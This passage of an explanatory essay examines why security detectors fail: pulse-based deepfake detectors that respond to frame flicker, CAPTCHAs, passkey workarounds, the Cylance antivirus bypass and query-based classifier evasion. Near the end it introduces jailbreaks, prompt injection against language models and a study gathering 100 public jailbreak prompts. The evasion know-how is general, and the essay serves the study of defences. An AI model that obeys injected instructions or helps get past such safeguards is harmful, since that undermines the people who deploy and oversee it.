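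Financial Express' *Google QR CAPTCHA controversy explained* reports that after the scan, Google's software on the phone uses cryptographic keys held in the phone's hardware to prove that the device is a genuine, certified Android phone. This resembles the remedy that Ousat and colleagues recommend, since an attacker cannot copy a phone's hardware the way they can move a browser profile. But if an attacker can use one $100 phone to approve 10,000 sessions, the phone adds only one cent to the cost of each.

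The QR code also excludes some legitimate users. People who run privacy-focused versions of Android without Google's services, such as GrapheneOS, may face repeated challenges or lose access. The QR code therefore makes forgery harder but weakens universality.

Websites can also ask people to sign in. In August 2026, Business Standard's *Why staying anonymous online could get much harder as AI bots multiply* reported that Google Search had asked some users in private windows to sign in to prove they were human. The article argues that an account is considerably harder for software to reproduce at scale than a solved puzzle. *Broken Gates* supports this for new accounts, which reCaptcha v3 rejected every time. But an attacker who can reuse one established account does not need to create many.

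### Secret keys and the ways around them

A well-kept cryptographic key is the hardest feature to forge. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, rely on such keys. When a user enrols, their device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each login the website sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who records a thousand logins still cannot produce the next signature, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one at the lengths now in use. The device also ties each signature to the website's address, so a signature made for a fake site will not work on the real one.

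A website that stores only public keys prevents the most common kind of theft, because it has no passwords to leak that a criminal could then try on hundreds of other websites. Ousat and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 22% of confirmed breaches.

Biometrics may be better used as a local lock on a secret, such as a key held on a phone. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), allow a service to accept a face or fingerprint only together with a physical authenticator, such as that phone. An attacker with a perfect copy of somebody's face still needs the phone.

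Xu and colleagues point out that a valid signature shows only that somebody who enrolled earlier has presented the right credential. A person, a simple script and an AI agent can all hold the same credential, so a key can identify Anna's account but can't show that the visitor is human. Anyone can also create a million new keys at almost no cost, so a website that wants to keep bots from opening accounts must link each key to something scarce, such as a certified phone or a checked identity document.

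The same limit applies to AI agents that sign their web requests. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, shows which agent or operator sent a request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on it to let a merchant link a registered agent to a customer and control the agent's payments. This gives the merchant much better evidence than the agent's mouse movements. But a registered operator can still run a dishonest agent, so the merchant has to decide which operators to trust. Financial Express reports that critics also complain that large companies' agents may pass with a signature while people with privacy-focused phones fail the QR check.

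Lyu expects the main defence against deepfakes to shift from looking for flaws in the picture to proving where media came from. A camera or editing program can sign a file, and a viewer's software can then detect any later change. A forger would need a trusted signing key, which is much harder to get than realistic blinking. But plenty of genuine video is still unsigned, so viewers cannot treat every unsigned clip as fake. Somebody could also point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. The signature would correctly show that the camera recorded the scene, but not that the scene was real.

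When a key is too hard to forge, attackers can look for a step that does not use it. After a successful login, a website usually gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Malware that copies the cookie can give an intruder the open session without any signature. An intruder can also try to enrol their own key on the victim's account, which would make every later login with that key cryptographically valid. Or the intruder can claim to have lost the key and go through account recovery. Callers took over Mat Honan's Apple account in a similar way, by claiming to have forgotten the password.

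As with fallback checks, attackers can pick the easiest route. If forging a signature would cost billions of dollars and a stolen session costs $10, an attacker will buy the session. A service can make the attack more expensive by asking for a new signature before it sends money or enrols another key, so that a copied cookie is not enough. It must protect account recovery just as carefully, because recovery has to work without a signature for customers who really have lost their phones.

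## Detectors that measure something other than the feature they name

A cryptographic signature check measures what it is intended to measure, but designers of learned detectors have less assurance of this. They name a feature and train a model on examples, but they cannot easily tell which properties of the examples the model uses. Whether it measures the named feature therefore has to be tested separately. The most thorough tests of this kind concern detectors that look for a human pulse in video.

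### How a camera picks up a pulse

Each heartbeat sends blood into the vessels of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the skin changes colour very slightly, and a camera can record the change. Engineers originally developed this technique to measure patients' pulses by video, according to *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025), a statement from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI.

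The software finds the face in each frame and averages the colour of its pixels, which cancels much of the camera's random noise. It then combines the averages for red, green and blue into one number per frame. A common formula, known as CHROM, is

$$S = X - \alpha Y, \qquad X = 3r - 2g, \qquad Y = 1.5r + g - 1.5b,$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the three averages, each divided by its mean over the clip, and $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of $X$ divided by that of $Y$. The subtraction is there to remove changes in lighting. If a lamp raises all three channels by 0.01, $X$ and $Y$ both rise by 0.01, and with $\alpha$ at 1 the changes cancel. Blood absorbs green light more strongly than red, so a simplified heartbeat might lower only $g$, by 0.001. Then $X$ rises by 0.002, $Y$ falls by 0.001 and $S$ rises by 0.003. Over several seconds $S$ traces the pulse, and its strongest frequency between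 about 0.7 and 4 cycles a second (42 to 240 beats a minute) gives the heart rate.

The formula is not specific to blood. Any flicker that changes the balance between the colours also shows up in $S$, whether it occurs on a cheek or on the wall behind it.

Designers of face generators wanted frames that look right to a viewer and had no reason to model blood circulation. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) compares a genuine video to a banknote, which carries physical and biological marks that forgers do not know how to reproduce. Its detector compares how colour changes over time in several parts of the face. Demir explained in Binghamton University's *Best way to detect ‘deepfake’ videos?* that the left and right cheeks show the same pulse in a real video, while a deepfake has no consistent pulse. The detector correctly classified 96% of videos in one standard collection and 91%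 of those the team gathered from the internet.

### Early signs that the cue was something else

In one *FakeCatcher* experiment, frequencies too high to be a pulse separated real videos from fake ones better than heart-rate frequencies did. Ciftci and colleagues used colour traces to pick out the real video from pairs of one real and one fake. They were right 88.5% of the time using only the frequencies of a normal heart rate, and 94.9% of the time using only those above 4.68 cycles a second, which would be a heart rate of over 280 beats a minute. They concluded that what counts as noise when measuring a heart rate can contain traces of the generator, and they deliberately kept it. That is sensible engineering, but it means the detector measures more than the pulse.

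They also ran several rival networks on whole frames but left out their own detector, because the background contains no biological signal. Including it could have settled the question, because a detector that did equally well on a patch of wall could not have been using a pulse.

The detector also wrongly flagged 23.6% of the real videos in the Celeb-DF collection, while catching 99.4% of the fakes. At those rates, if one uploaded video in 1,000 were fake, only about one alarm in 240 would be correct. Ciftci and colleagues attributed the errors to head movement, lighting, colour artefacts and the small number of real videos in the collection. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review, lists other conditions that weaken or corrupt the pulse signal, including compression, low resolution, make-up and variation in skin tone, so the software will not register everyone's pulse equally well.

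### Fakes that inherit a real pulse

In 2025 a team at Fraunhofer HHI tested whether deepfakes lack a pulse. They filmed twelve people in a studio and recorded some participants' heartbeats with medical sensors. They then made 858 fakes from the films by using a neural network to replace one participant's face with another's, and 32 more with DeepFaceLive, a program that swaps faces in real time. A face swap keeps the head movements and expressions of an existing film, called the driving video.

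The team then measured heart rates in the fakes, subtracting any signal that also appeared in the background, and found a plausible pulse in every one. The measured heart rate differed from the sensor readings by 1.85 beats a minute on average for the first method and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive, compared with 1.80 for genuine videos. It also followed the heart rate in the driving video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the first method and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. Fraunhofer HHI announced that the patterns "matched exactly", which overstates a correlation of 0.55. Nobody had tried to add a heartbeat. Peter Eisert, one of the researchers, told Popular Science (*Scientists warn deepfakes are about to become undetectable*) that small variations in the real person's skin tone pass into the fake along with the facial motion.

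A detector can therefore measure a pulse correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the pulse belongs to the person who was filmed. In the terms used earlier, exclusivity has failed without an adaptive attacker. Eisert told BBC Science Focus, in *Deepfakes have heartbeats*, that this happens to all deepfake detectors, which work nicely for a couple of years until the fakes improve.

The experiment was small, and its even lighting, white background and nearly still subjects made pulse easier to measure. In FaceForensics++, an older and more heavily compressed collection, the correlation between a fake and its driving video ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Many fakes in circulation, and many genuine videos, may therefore carry no usable pulse.

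The team proposed analyzing how blood moves through different parts of the face instead of measuring one overall pulse. Blood reaches each region at a slightly different moment, and a face swap that carries over the pulse rhythm may still get these timing differences wrong. In a preliminary test, a neural network trained on maps of local blood flow reached an AUC of 0.874. The test did not establish whether the network used the blood flow or some other trace that the generator left in the maps.

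### A pulse test that works on the wallpaper

Talking-face generators animate a single photograph to match a sound recording. The resulting deepfakes have no driving video from which to inherit a heartbeat, so a pulse test should work on them if it works on any deepfake.

In *PulseGuard* (July 2026), Othmane Harraq and Tamer Aldwairi of Temple University built a pulse-based deepfake detector. They extracted a pulse trace from each video with RhythmFormer, a neural network trained to measure heart rates, and reached an AUC of 0.826 on seven talking-face generators. They also tested an older pulse-based detector, DeepFakesON-Phys, which scored 0.576 on the talking faces, although its designers had reported 0.999 on face swaps. Harraq and Aldwairi did not claim that their own signal came from a heart, and they repeated this caution two months later in *Complementary rPPG-Derived and Lip-Region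 Frequency Cues for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection* (2026).

In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) tested what pulse-based deepfake detectors use. They took the first 160 frames of every video in Celeb-DF++, a collection of real celebrity videos and fakes from 22 generators, and trained a small neural network on the pulse trace that CHROM extracted. It separated real videos from talking-face fakes with an AUC of 0.998, while the same network trained on RhythmFormer's trace reached 0.869. RhythmFormer measures pulses much better than CHROM, so its trace should have given the higher AUC if the network were detecting fakes by their pulse.

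They followed this with a series of controls, each aimed at one possible explanation.

| What the researchers did to the CHROM detector | Result on talking-face fakes | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Used a patch of background instead of the face | AUC 0.998, the same as for the face | The cue comes from skin |
| Shuffled the order of the frames | AUC 0.521 | The overall colour of a clip gives it away |
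| Kept only heart-rate frequencies, then only higher ones | AUC 0.943, then 0.992 | The cue lies mainly in the heartbeat |
| Gave all videos the same frame rate, face size and encoding | AUC 0.986 | The file format gives fakes away |
| Added a synthetic pulse to the fakes' traces | 2.5% passed as real, up from 2.0% | Fakes fail because they lack a pulse |
| Removed heart-rate frequencies from the real traces | 3.7% flagged as fake, up from 2.0% | Real videos pass because they have one |

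The background result is the most telling, but a face might tint the light on the wall behind it, so this result alone would leave some doubt. Adding a pulse with the average strength of the heart-rate band in real videos changed the verdict on about two of the 384 fakes, which removes much of that doubt. Removing other frequency bands of the same width from the real videos caused more false alarms (9.0% and 15.7%) than removing the heartbeat.

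The detector responded to colour changes much faster than a heartbeat. A video with 25 frames a second cannot record anything faster than 12.5 cycles a second, the rate at which a colour alternates with every frame. The talking-face fakes had 26% of their signal power between 12 and 12.5 cycles a second, compared with 1.4% for real videos. When Harraq and Aldwairi raised the real traces to the same level in that band, the detector flagged 99.8% of them. When they removed everything above 8 cycles a second from the fake traces, it accepted 97%. They changed the extracted traces, not finished videos, so the results show what the detector responds to but not how an edited video would fare.

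### Where the flicker comes from

To test whether generators add this flicker, the researchers had one called LivePortrait recreate 199 real videos, each from its own first frame. The recreations had the same person, movements and final encoding as the originals. The detector could still tell the recreated faces from the originals, with an AUC of 0.931 when LivePortrait produced the whole face crop. When LivePortrait instead rebuilt each frame from that frame itself, the AUC was 0.582, close to chance. A second generator showed the same pattern somewhat more weakly, but it had no frame-by-frame mode to compare.

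Harraq and Aldwairi suggest that a generator working from a still image makes small colour errors in each frame that are unrelated to those in the next. They call this a hypothesis, because testing it would require access to the inside of the generators. It fits their results on face swaps, which keep real footage around the face. There, the background was a much worse cue than the face (0.720 against 0.888). This also shows that the background control can identify the face as the better cue, which makes its result on talking faces more convincing.

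### Real videos from somewhere else

To a large extent, the detector had also learned to treat a video as fake if it had not gone through the Celeb-DF process. When Harraq and Aldwairi took the version trained on talking-face fakes and tested it on the real videos in FaceForensics++, it flagged 99.1% of them as fake. It flagged only 1% of another set of real videos, which the makers of Celeb-DF had collected from YouTube in the same way as their celebrity videos.

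A model can easily learn to tell two collections of genuine videos apart. The same kind of network reached an AUC of 1.000 when trained to separate the real videos of Celeb-DF from those of FaceForensics++. With randomly assigned labels it stayed near 0.5, so it was not simply memorising. The problem extends beyond pulse detectors. A detector built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, flagged 86% of the real FaceForensics++ videos as fake.

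None of this would appear in an ordinary test, where the training and test videos come from the same collection. An operator who relied on the AUC of 0.998 and ran the detector on videos from a different source could reject nearly every legitimate user.

Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut feature. It predicts the right answer in a particular set of examples but has nothing to do with the task the model is supposed to learn. Harraq and Aldwairi cite two others from research on fakes. In two widely used audio collections, the fake recordings tended to begin with a short silence, which was enough to identify them. In image collections, the real and generated pictures came in different compression formats.

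The way researchers split and sample their data can also introduce shortcuts. In the official Celeb-DF++ split, every fake in the test set shows a person who also appears in the training set. A weak detector combining pulse and lip features scored 0.929 on a custom test that reused real test videos in training, but 0.634 when no person appeared in both the training and test sets. The CLIP detector's score fell by only 0.05 with the same change, so such a leak can make a poor detector look almost as good as a strong one. On FaceForensics++, the detection score rose from 0.694 to 0.901 when clips came from the whole length of real videos but only the beginning of fakes. *PulseGuard* had used this uneven sampling four months earlier and acknowledged that it was uncontrolled.

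Harraq and Aldwairi therefore ask anyone proposing a physiological detector to publish more than its accuracy. They want results on the background and on shuffled frames, separate results inside and outside the heart-rate band, and identical sampling and encoding of real and fake videos. They also want tests on real videos from other sources and train-test splits in which no person appears on both sides. Most of this takes little extra work once the detector exists.

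### Does it matter, if the detector works?

Flicker separates the talking-face fakes in one collection from real videos almost perfectly, which is a fair reason to keep using the detector on that collection. It is a weaker reason to rely on the detector for security, because designers use the name of a feature to judge how hard it is to forge. Ciftci was not too worried about publishing *FakeCatcher*, since he thought forgers who knew little of the science could not adapt without significant changes to their software. That might hold for a while if the test really measured blood flow. If it measures flicker between frames, a forger needs only a generator with steadier colours, which developers already want because viewers prefer them. The designer would then have greatly overestimated how hard the feature was to forge.

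Ciftci and colleagues planned to explore a generator trained to reproduce biological signals, and wrote that it would put an expiration date on their own work. *FactorizePhys* (2024), a paper on measuring pulses by camera, similarly points out that a program that measures pulses accurately also finds one in computer-made avatars with an artificial pulse built in, so a fake with an embedded pulse could fool it. The detectors in *Pulse or Provenance?* have the opposite fault, since they hardly reacted when the researchers supplied a pulse.

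The study has limits, most of which Harraq and Aldwairi state. They had no sensor readings for the people in the videos, so they can show that the detectors do not rely mainly on a pulse, but not that every fake lacks one. The test set contained about 100 real videos of nine people, and the recreation experiment had only 32 to 34 clips of each kind. Some of the fast flicker may come from how the generators' output was encoded, because the talking-face fakes had much more of it than the recreated videos. Harraq and Aldwairi also built their own detectors, modeled on published ones. DeepFakesON-Phys was the only published system they could run, and it again did little better than chance.

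### What defenders of the pulse can reply

Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) provide the best evidence for physiological cues in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, using the kind of sensor readings that Harraq and Aldwairi lacked. They took 198 real face videos of 81 people from two collections whose subjects had worn pulse sensors. From these they made 1,188 fakes, half by face swapping and half by motion transfer, in which a second person's movements animate the subject's face. They then compared the pulse that software recovered from each video with the sensor's record.

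| Videos | Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Correlation with the true pulse | AUC using pulse features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.1 | 0.75 | – |
| Face swap | 5.7 | 0.67 | 0.893 |
| Motion transfer | 12.5 | 0.47 | 0.953 |

The first two columns of figures show that faking a video damages its pulse, and that motion transfer damages it far more than face swapping. This agrees with the Fraunhofer HHI finding that face swaps inherit much of the driving person's heartbeat. The last column is harder to interpret because the detector received 96 internal features of a network trained to measure pulses, and these could also carry flicker or other traces of the generator. Yang and colleagues did not report results for the background, for shuffled frames or for separate frequency bands, so their paper does not show that the detector responds to the damaged pulse. It appeared two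 months before *Pulse or Provenance?*, so it is not an answer to that paper.

Directly comparing the pulse recovered from a video with a sensor's record works much less well for face swaps than for motion transfer. Using only the average mismatch between the two, Yang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.655 for face swaps and 0.934 for motion transfer. The check also requires a sensor reading of the person in the suspicious video, which nobody has outside the laboratory.

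In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi removed the heart-rate band from real traces, and the RhythmFormer detector flagged 13.7% of them. It flagged 5.1% and 1.4% when they removed other bands of equal width, so this detector does use the frequencies where a pulse would be. It was also the least accurate of the four they tested, with an AUC of 0.869 on talking faces and 0.509 on face swaps. A test that measures something close to a pulse may therefore be possible, but on this evidence it would help only modestly against talking faces and hardly at all against face swaps.

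Local blood flow remains the most promising reply, partly because it was in the original argument. Demir's point about the two cheeks concerned agreement across the face, and an inherited heart rate does not refute it. The same controls are needed to test whether a detector can measure that agreement or is measuring flicker that differs between the cheeks.

### The antivirus product that trusted a video game

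A shortcut can also make a detector misjudge malicious files as safe. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported one in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a learned model to judge whether a file was malicious. The model relied heavily on the text strings inside a file and treated strings from one video game as strong evidence that the file was safe. Adding those strings to malicious files changed the product's verdict without changing the harm the files did. This worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

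BlackBerry, which had recently bought Cylance, confirmed the flaw but disputed that it was a universal bypass, describing it as a way around one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company said it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and was updating customers' computers. The changes included checking for manipulated features and removing the features that were easiest to tamper with.

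The attack resembles the one in which Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers added good words to their messages, though those words were at least typical of legitimate mail in general. Resemblance to one game is very weak evidence that a file is safe, and customers had no way to see that a "safe" verdict could rest on it. BlackBerry was right that the rest of the product might still have stopped an attack, since the researchers had measured only the verdict on files. But a 90% success rate with strings from a single program shows how much a learned model can depend on a property that nobody would have chosen as a detection rule.

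### Feeding the system behind the camera

Every detector discussed so far assumes that the video shows what a camera saw. In a remote identity check, where a customer proves who they are on a phone or laptop, an attacker can break that assumption in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds something in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts data between the camera and the analysis software, so the software doesn't analyse what the camera saw.

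Even if the detector is perfect, injection defeats the assumption that signs of life in the video mean the person is present. Suppose an attacker injects a genuine old recording of Anna. Her face matches, she blinks, and her pulse is real and looks natural in both cheeks. The only false thing is the implication that she is there now.

Modern checks easily detect a screen held up to the camera, as Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. This gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera with injection attacks. In Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics described three places where these attacks occur: the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection to the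 remote service that makes the decision. He said that vendors disagree about which of these they are responsible for. He also said that attacks using software that imitates a phone "mostly don't work" against systems built to detect injection.

One defence is to ask for something that an old recording is unlikely to contain. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described a check that shows shapes on the user's screen in random order and looks for their reflections in the eyes. If the app shows one of four shapes five times in a row, a recording made beforehand has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching. The random number in a passkey login serves the same purpose. But an attacker needs no secret to pass the reflection check, so it protects users only while generating the right reflections in real time is difficult. Schuckers herself claimed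 that the check "really raises the bar".

She also reported that in most of the benchmark collections her laboratory examined, the face swaps did not match the person they were supposed to imitate. A detector trained on these collections learns from fakes that a face-matching step might have rejected anyway, and may do worse on fakes that would get through.

### Standards and tests for the two attacks

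Testing for presentation attacks is well established, with an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107, and laboratories that certify products against it. Standards for injection attacks are newer. They need expertise in both computer security and biometrics, so ISO set up a joint group from the two fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*.

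CEN, the European standards body, approved *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) as a technical specification for provisional use, initially for three years. After two years, CEN's members are due to comment on whether it should become a full European standard. ISO is basing its own standard, ISO/IEC 25456, on the European one. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists the ISO standard as a working draft, and publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The ISO standard will probably grade attacks by complexity. Another project, described in ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would set common methods for testing deepfake detectors and reporting the results, so that buyers can compare detectors.

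Laboratories have begun to test products. In June 2026, the American laboratory iBeta started offering injection tests against the European specification, up to its Level 3. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has revised its face verification certification to match NIST's identity guidelines more closely and now includes more people in its Level 2 tests.

The number and variety of legitimate users in a test affect how reliable a certificate is. The European specification requires tests with legitimate users as well as attacks, according to BSI, the British standards body. Otherwise, a product that rejected everybody would get a perfect score. The result still depends on whose faces and which phones the laboratory used. The detectors in *Pulse or Provenance?* would have passed a test with real videos from their own collection and failed one with real videos from FaceForensics++.

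## How attackers and testers find the assumption

A laboratory certificate shows how a product performed against the attacks the testers chose. Attackers can choose others, and the most useful ones violate an assumption the product relies on. Identifying that assumption may take thousands of attempts or none.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Designers often publish their assumptions. Li and colleagues described the blink test in a paper, and within weeks they received links to deepfakes that blinked. Companies also advertise what their products check, so a forger can learn from a sales page that a product looks for signs of life.

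Attackers can also learn from the system's decisions by changing one thing at a time. If a rejection turns into an acceptance, they know which change mattered. Ousat and colleagues used this method, swapping only the browser, and found that reCaptcha v3 responded to an established account.

Repeated attempts can get an account blocked, so some attackers will prefer to practise elsewhere. They can train a substitute model for the same task on similar data, develop attacks on it, and try only the successful ones on the real system. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this approach against detectors of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a classifier go wrong. In one test on handwritten digits, 90% of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the real system, and slightly larger alterations raised that to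 98%. The substitute had the same design as the target, which favours the attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that even the best attacks developed on a substitute typically succeed less than half the time, so a defence that resists them may still be weak.

Many attackers exploit weaknesses that other people found, which takes little skill. Customers of a CAPTCHA-solving service buy tokens that the website will accept, without learning what the check measures. Other methods are shared for free. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, gathered 100 prompts that people use to get past the safety training of language models, most of them from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord.

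### How many questions reveal a cheap evasion

Lowd and Meek turned probing into a mathematical problem. A classifier $c$ labels each input $x$ as malicious ($c(x)=1$) or harmless ($c(x)=0$). The attacker starts with one input of each kind, can submit any other input and see its label, and pays a cost $a(x)$ for using $x$, such as the sales lost by rewording an advertisement. The cheapest evasion costs

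$$\text{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x).$$

Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker can always find an evasion with a cost at most $k$ times this minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Doubling the number of features multiplies the queries by a roughly constant factor if growth is polynomial, whereas adding a single feature can double them if growth is exponential.

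An attacker can estimate the weights of a linear classifier by querying it. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the features are continuous and the attacker has one blocked input and one accepted input. The attacker changes the blocked input into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label changes. The feature changed at that step must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's two values to find where the label changes. A similar search gives the weight of every other feature relative to the first. Twenty halvings shrink an interval about a millionfold, so a few thousand queries would be enough to closely estimate the weights of a classifier with 100 features.

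The attacker then needs to change only one feature, if the cost of each change is proportional to its size. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. Each unit of change in feature A lowers it by 2 and costs $1, while each unit of change in feature B lowers it by 3 and costs $3. Using A alone costs $3, using B alone costs $6, and any mixture falls in between.

Features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But an attacker can get past a filter without knowing which features matter. If all changes count equally, a simple procedure of undoing and swapping changes always ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

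Some classifiers resist probing. Suppose one accepts only two inputs, and the attacker has one of them but the other would serve the attacker better. The classifier labels all other inputs "malicious", so failed queries give no hint of where the better input is. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion combinations to try. A password check is secure for the same reason, since a nearly correct password gets the same answer as a completely wrong one.

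Lowd and Meek tested the procedure on the two spam filters from their good-word study, running it 1,000 times for each filter and word list. The table shows medians for the successful runs.

| Words the spammer could use | Naive Bayes: changes to the email | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: changes to the email | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
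| 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |

Over half the evasions had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The shorter list raised the cost slightly but cut the number of messages about tenfold, so an attacker who knows a little about which features matter needs far less probing. The procedure could not start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because no change to the words in the body altered the label.

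*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result beyond linear classifiers to those whose accepted or rejected inputs form a convex region, meaning that any point between two members of the region also belongs to it. One example is a detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour. The attacker again needs only polynomially many queries and does not have to map the boundary.

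Both results assume that the attacker knows the features and gets a reliable label for every query. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the labels are noisy, when the filter changes, or when test queries are impractical.

Defenders can also limit what each answer reveals. Some systems return a score as well as a decision, and attackers can use small changes in the score to find an input that evades the system. One defence, AAA, distorts the scores to mislead attackers without changing any decision. It relies on attackers continuing to search in one direction. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, showed that the share of images classified correctly under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% when the attacker reversed direction after getting stuck. Their replacement distorts scores less predictably, but they acknowledge that it has no effect on attackers who use only the final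 decision.

### What attackers do in practice

Attackers often learn much less from a deployed system's answers than this theory assumes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook fights spam with four layers of checks, which look in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The response may also vary between banning the user, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA and waiting.

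A simplified example shows why this slows probing. Suppose a spammer has five ideas for getting past each of the four layers, and one idea per layer works. If the system named the layer that blocked each attempt, the spammer would need at most 20 attempts. If it returns only "blocked", the spammer may have to try every combination, up to $5^4 = 625$. The automation layer also makes rapid attempts harder. Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how much spam gets through all four layers, so the case does not show how well the design works.

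They also looked for evasion in the records of a commercial phishing detector that analyses screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions, then classified the tactics.

| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
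| Cropped parts of the page | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Added background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined tactics. Most of these tactics break the assumption that a page imitating a company will display its name and logo in a form that software can read. None requires knowledge of machine learning, and phishers have used some of them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that a few pages came from a more mathematical method, since the result can look the same. Their sample also contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would not include a better evasion that the detector accepted with high confidence.

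In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors but looked the same to a visitor. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two specialists, used the fewest queries and made their last submission after 42 days, although they spent part of that time waiting to see what their rivals did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The team that used 9,982 queries had automated its work and probably spent little human effort on it. An attack that uses few queries can therefore take a lot of skilled labour, and a limit on queries mainly hinders attackers who rely on automation.

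### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Testers can look for the assumption before attackers do. In an adaptive evaluation, testers who know how the defence works design attacks against it. This measures how well the defence performs against attackers who know about the check, which the ordinary test on past attacks cannot do.

Carlini and Wagner applied the method to ten detectors of adversarial examples, with three levels of attacker knowledge. The first attacker did not know that a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its design but not its parameters. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten were significantly less effective than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack than the designers had. None withstood the second attacker. Two of the detectors had learned from examples to recognise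 altered images, and on handwritten digits they caught at least 98% of the first attacker's images. They caught none of the second attacker's, whose alterations had to be only about 10% larger.

The designers had generally assumed that altered images differ intrinsically from natural ones. One detector, for instance, flagged images whose representation inside the network was unlike that of ordinary images of the same class. By this measure, the altered image was more typical than the original 80% of the time on a standard collection of small colour photographs. The unusual properties came from the attack programs that designers had tested against, and altered images in general did not share them. The most resistant detector checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when parts of the network were randomly switched off. It forced attackers to make alterations about five times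 as large on the photographs, but people still could not see them.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from leading conferences and got around all of them. For each one, they read the paper and the code, wrote down hypotheses about why the defence might fail, and tested them. One defence relied on the assumption that random noise would change the classifier's output more for an altered image than for an ordinary one. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues observed that existing attacks produced images that were either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or classified with unusually high confidence. Both traits made the images detectable, but an attack could succeed without them. When Tramèr and colleagues used images with neither trait, the defence detected none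 and the classifier got every one wrong.

Some defences failed only partly. Tramèr and colleagues expected one set of detectors to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the share of altered images it handled correctly fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. The designers' own adaptive attack had wasted effort fooling detectors that did not affect the decision.

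Standard testing programs have since improved, but they also contain assumptions. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that gives every class a decoy and treats an answer of "decoy cat" as "cat". The usual program was designed only to move images out of the correct class, and many ended up in the decoy, which the defence still counted as correct. Measured this way, the defence classified 58.61% of images correctly under attack. When Yu and colleagues changed the test to avoid the decoy as well, the figure was 29.52%.

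A review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that training a model on adversarial examples remains effective in adaptive tests. But this method scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of alteration.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that designers of defences for language models went back to testing them on fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions for the model, and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids.

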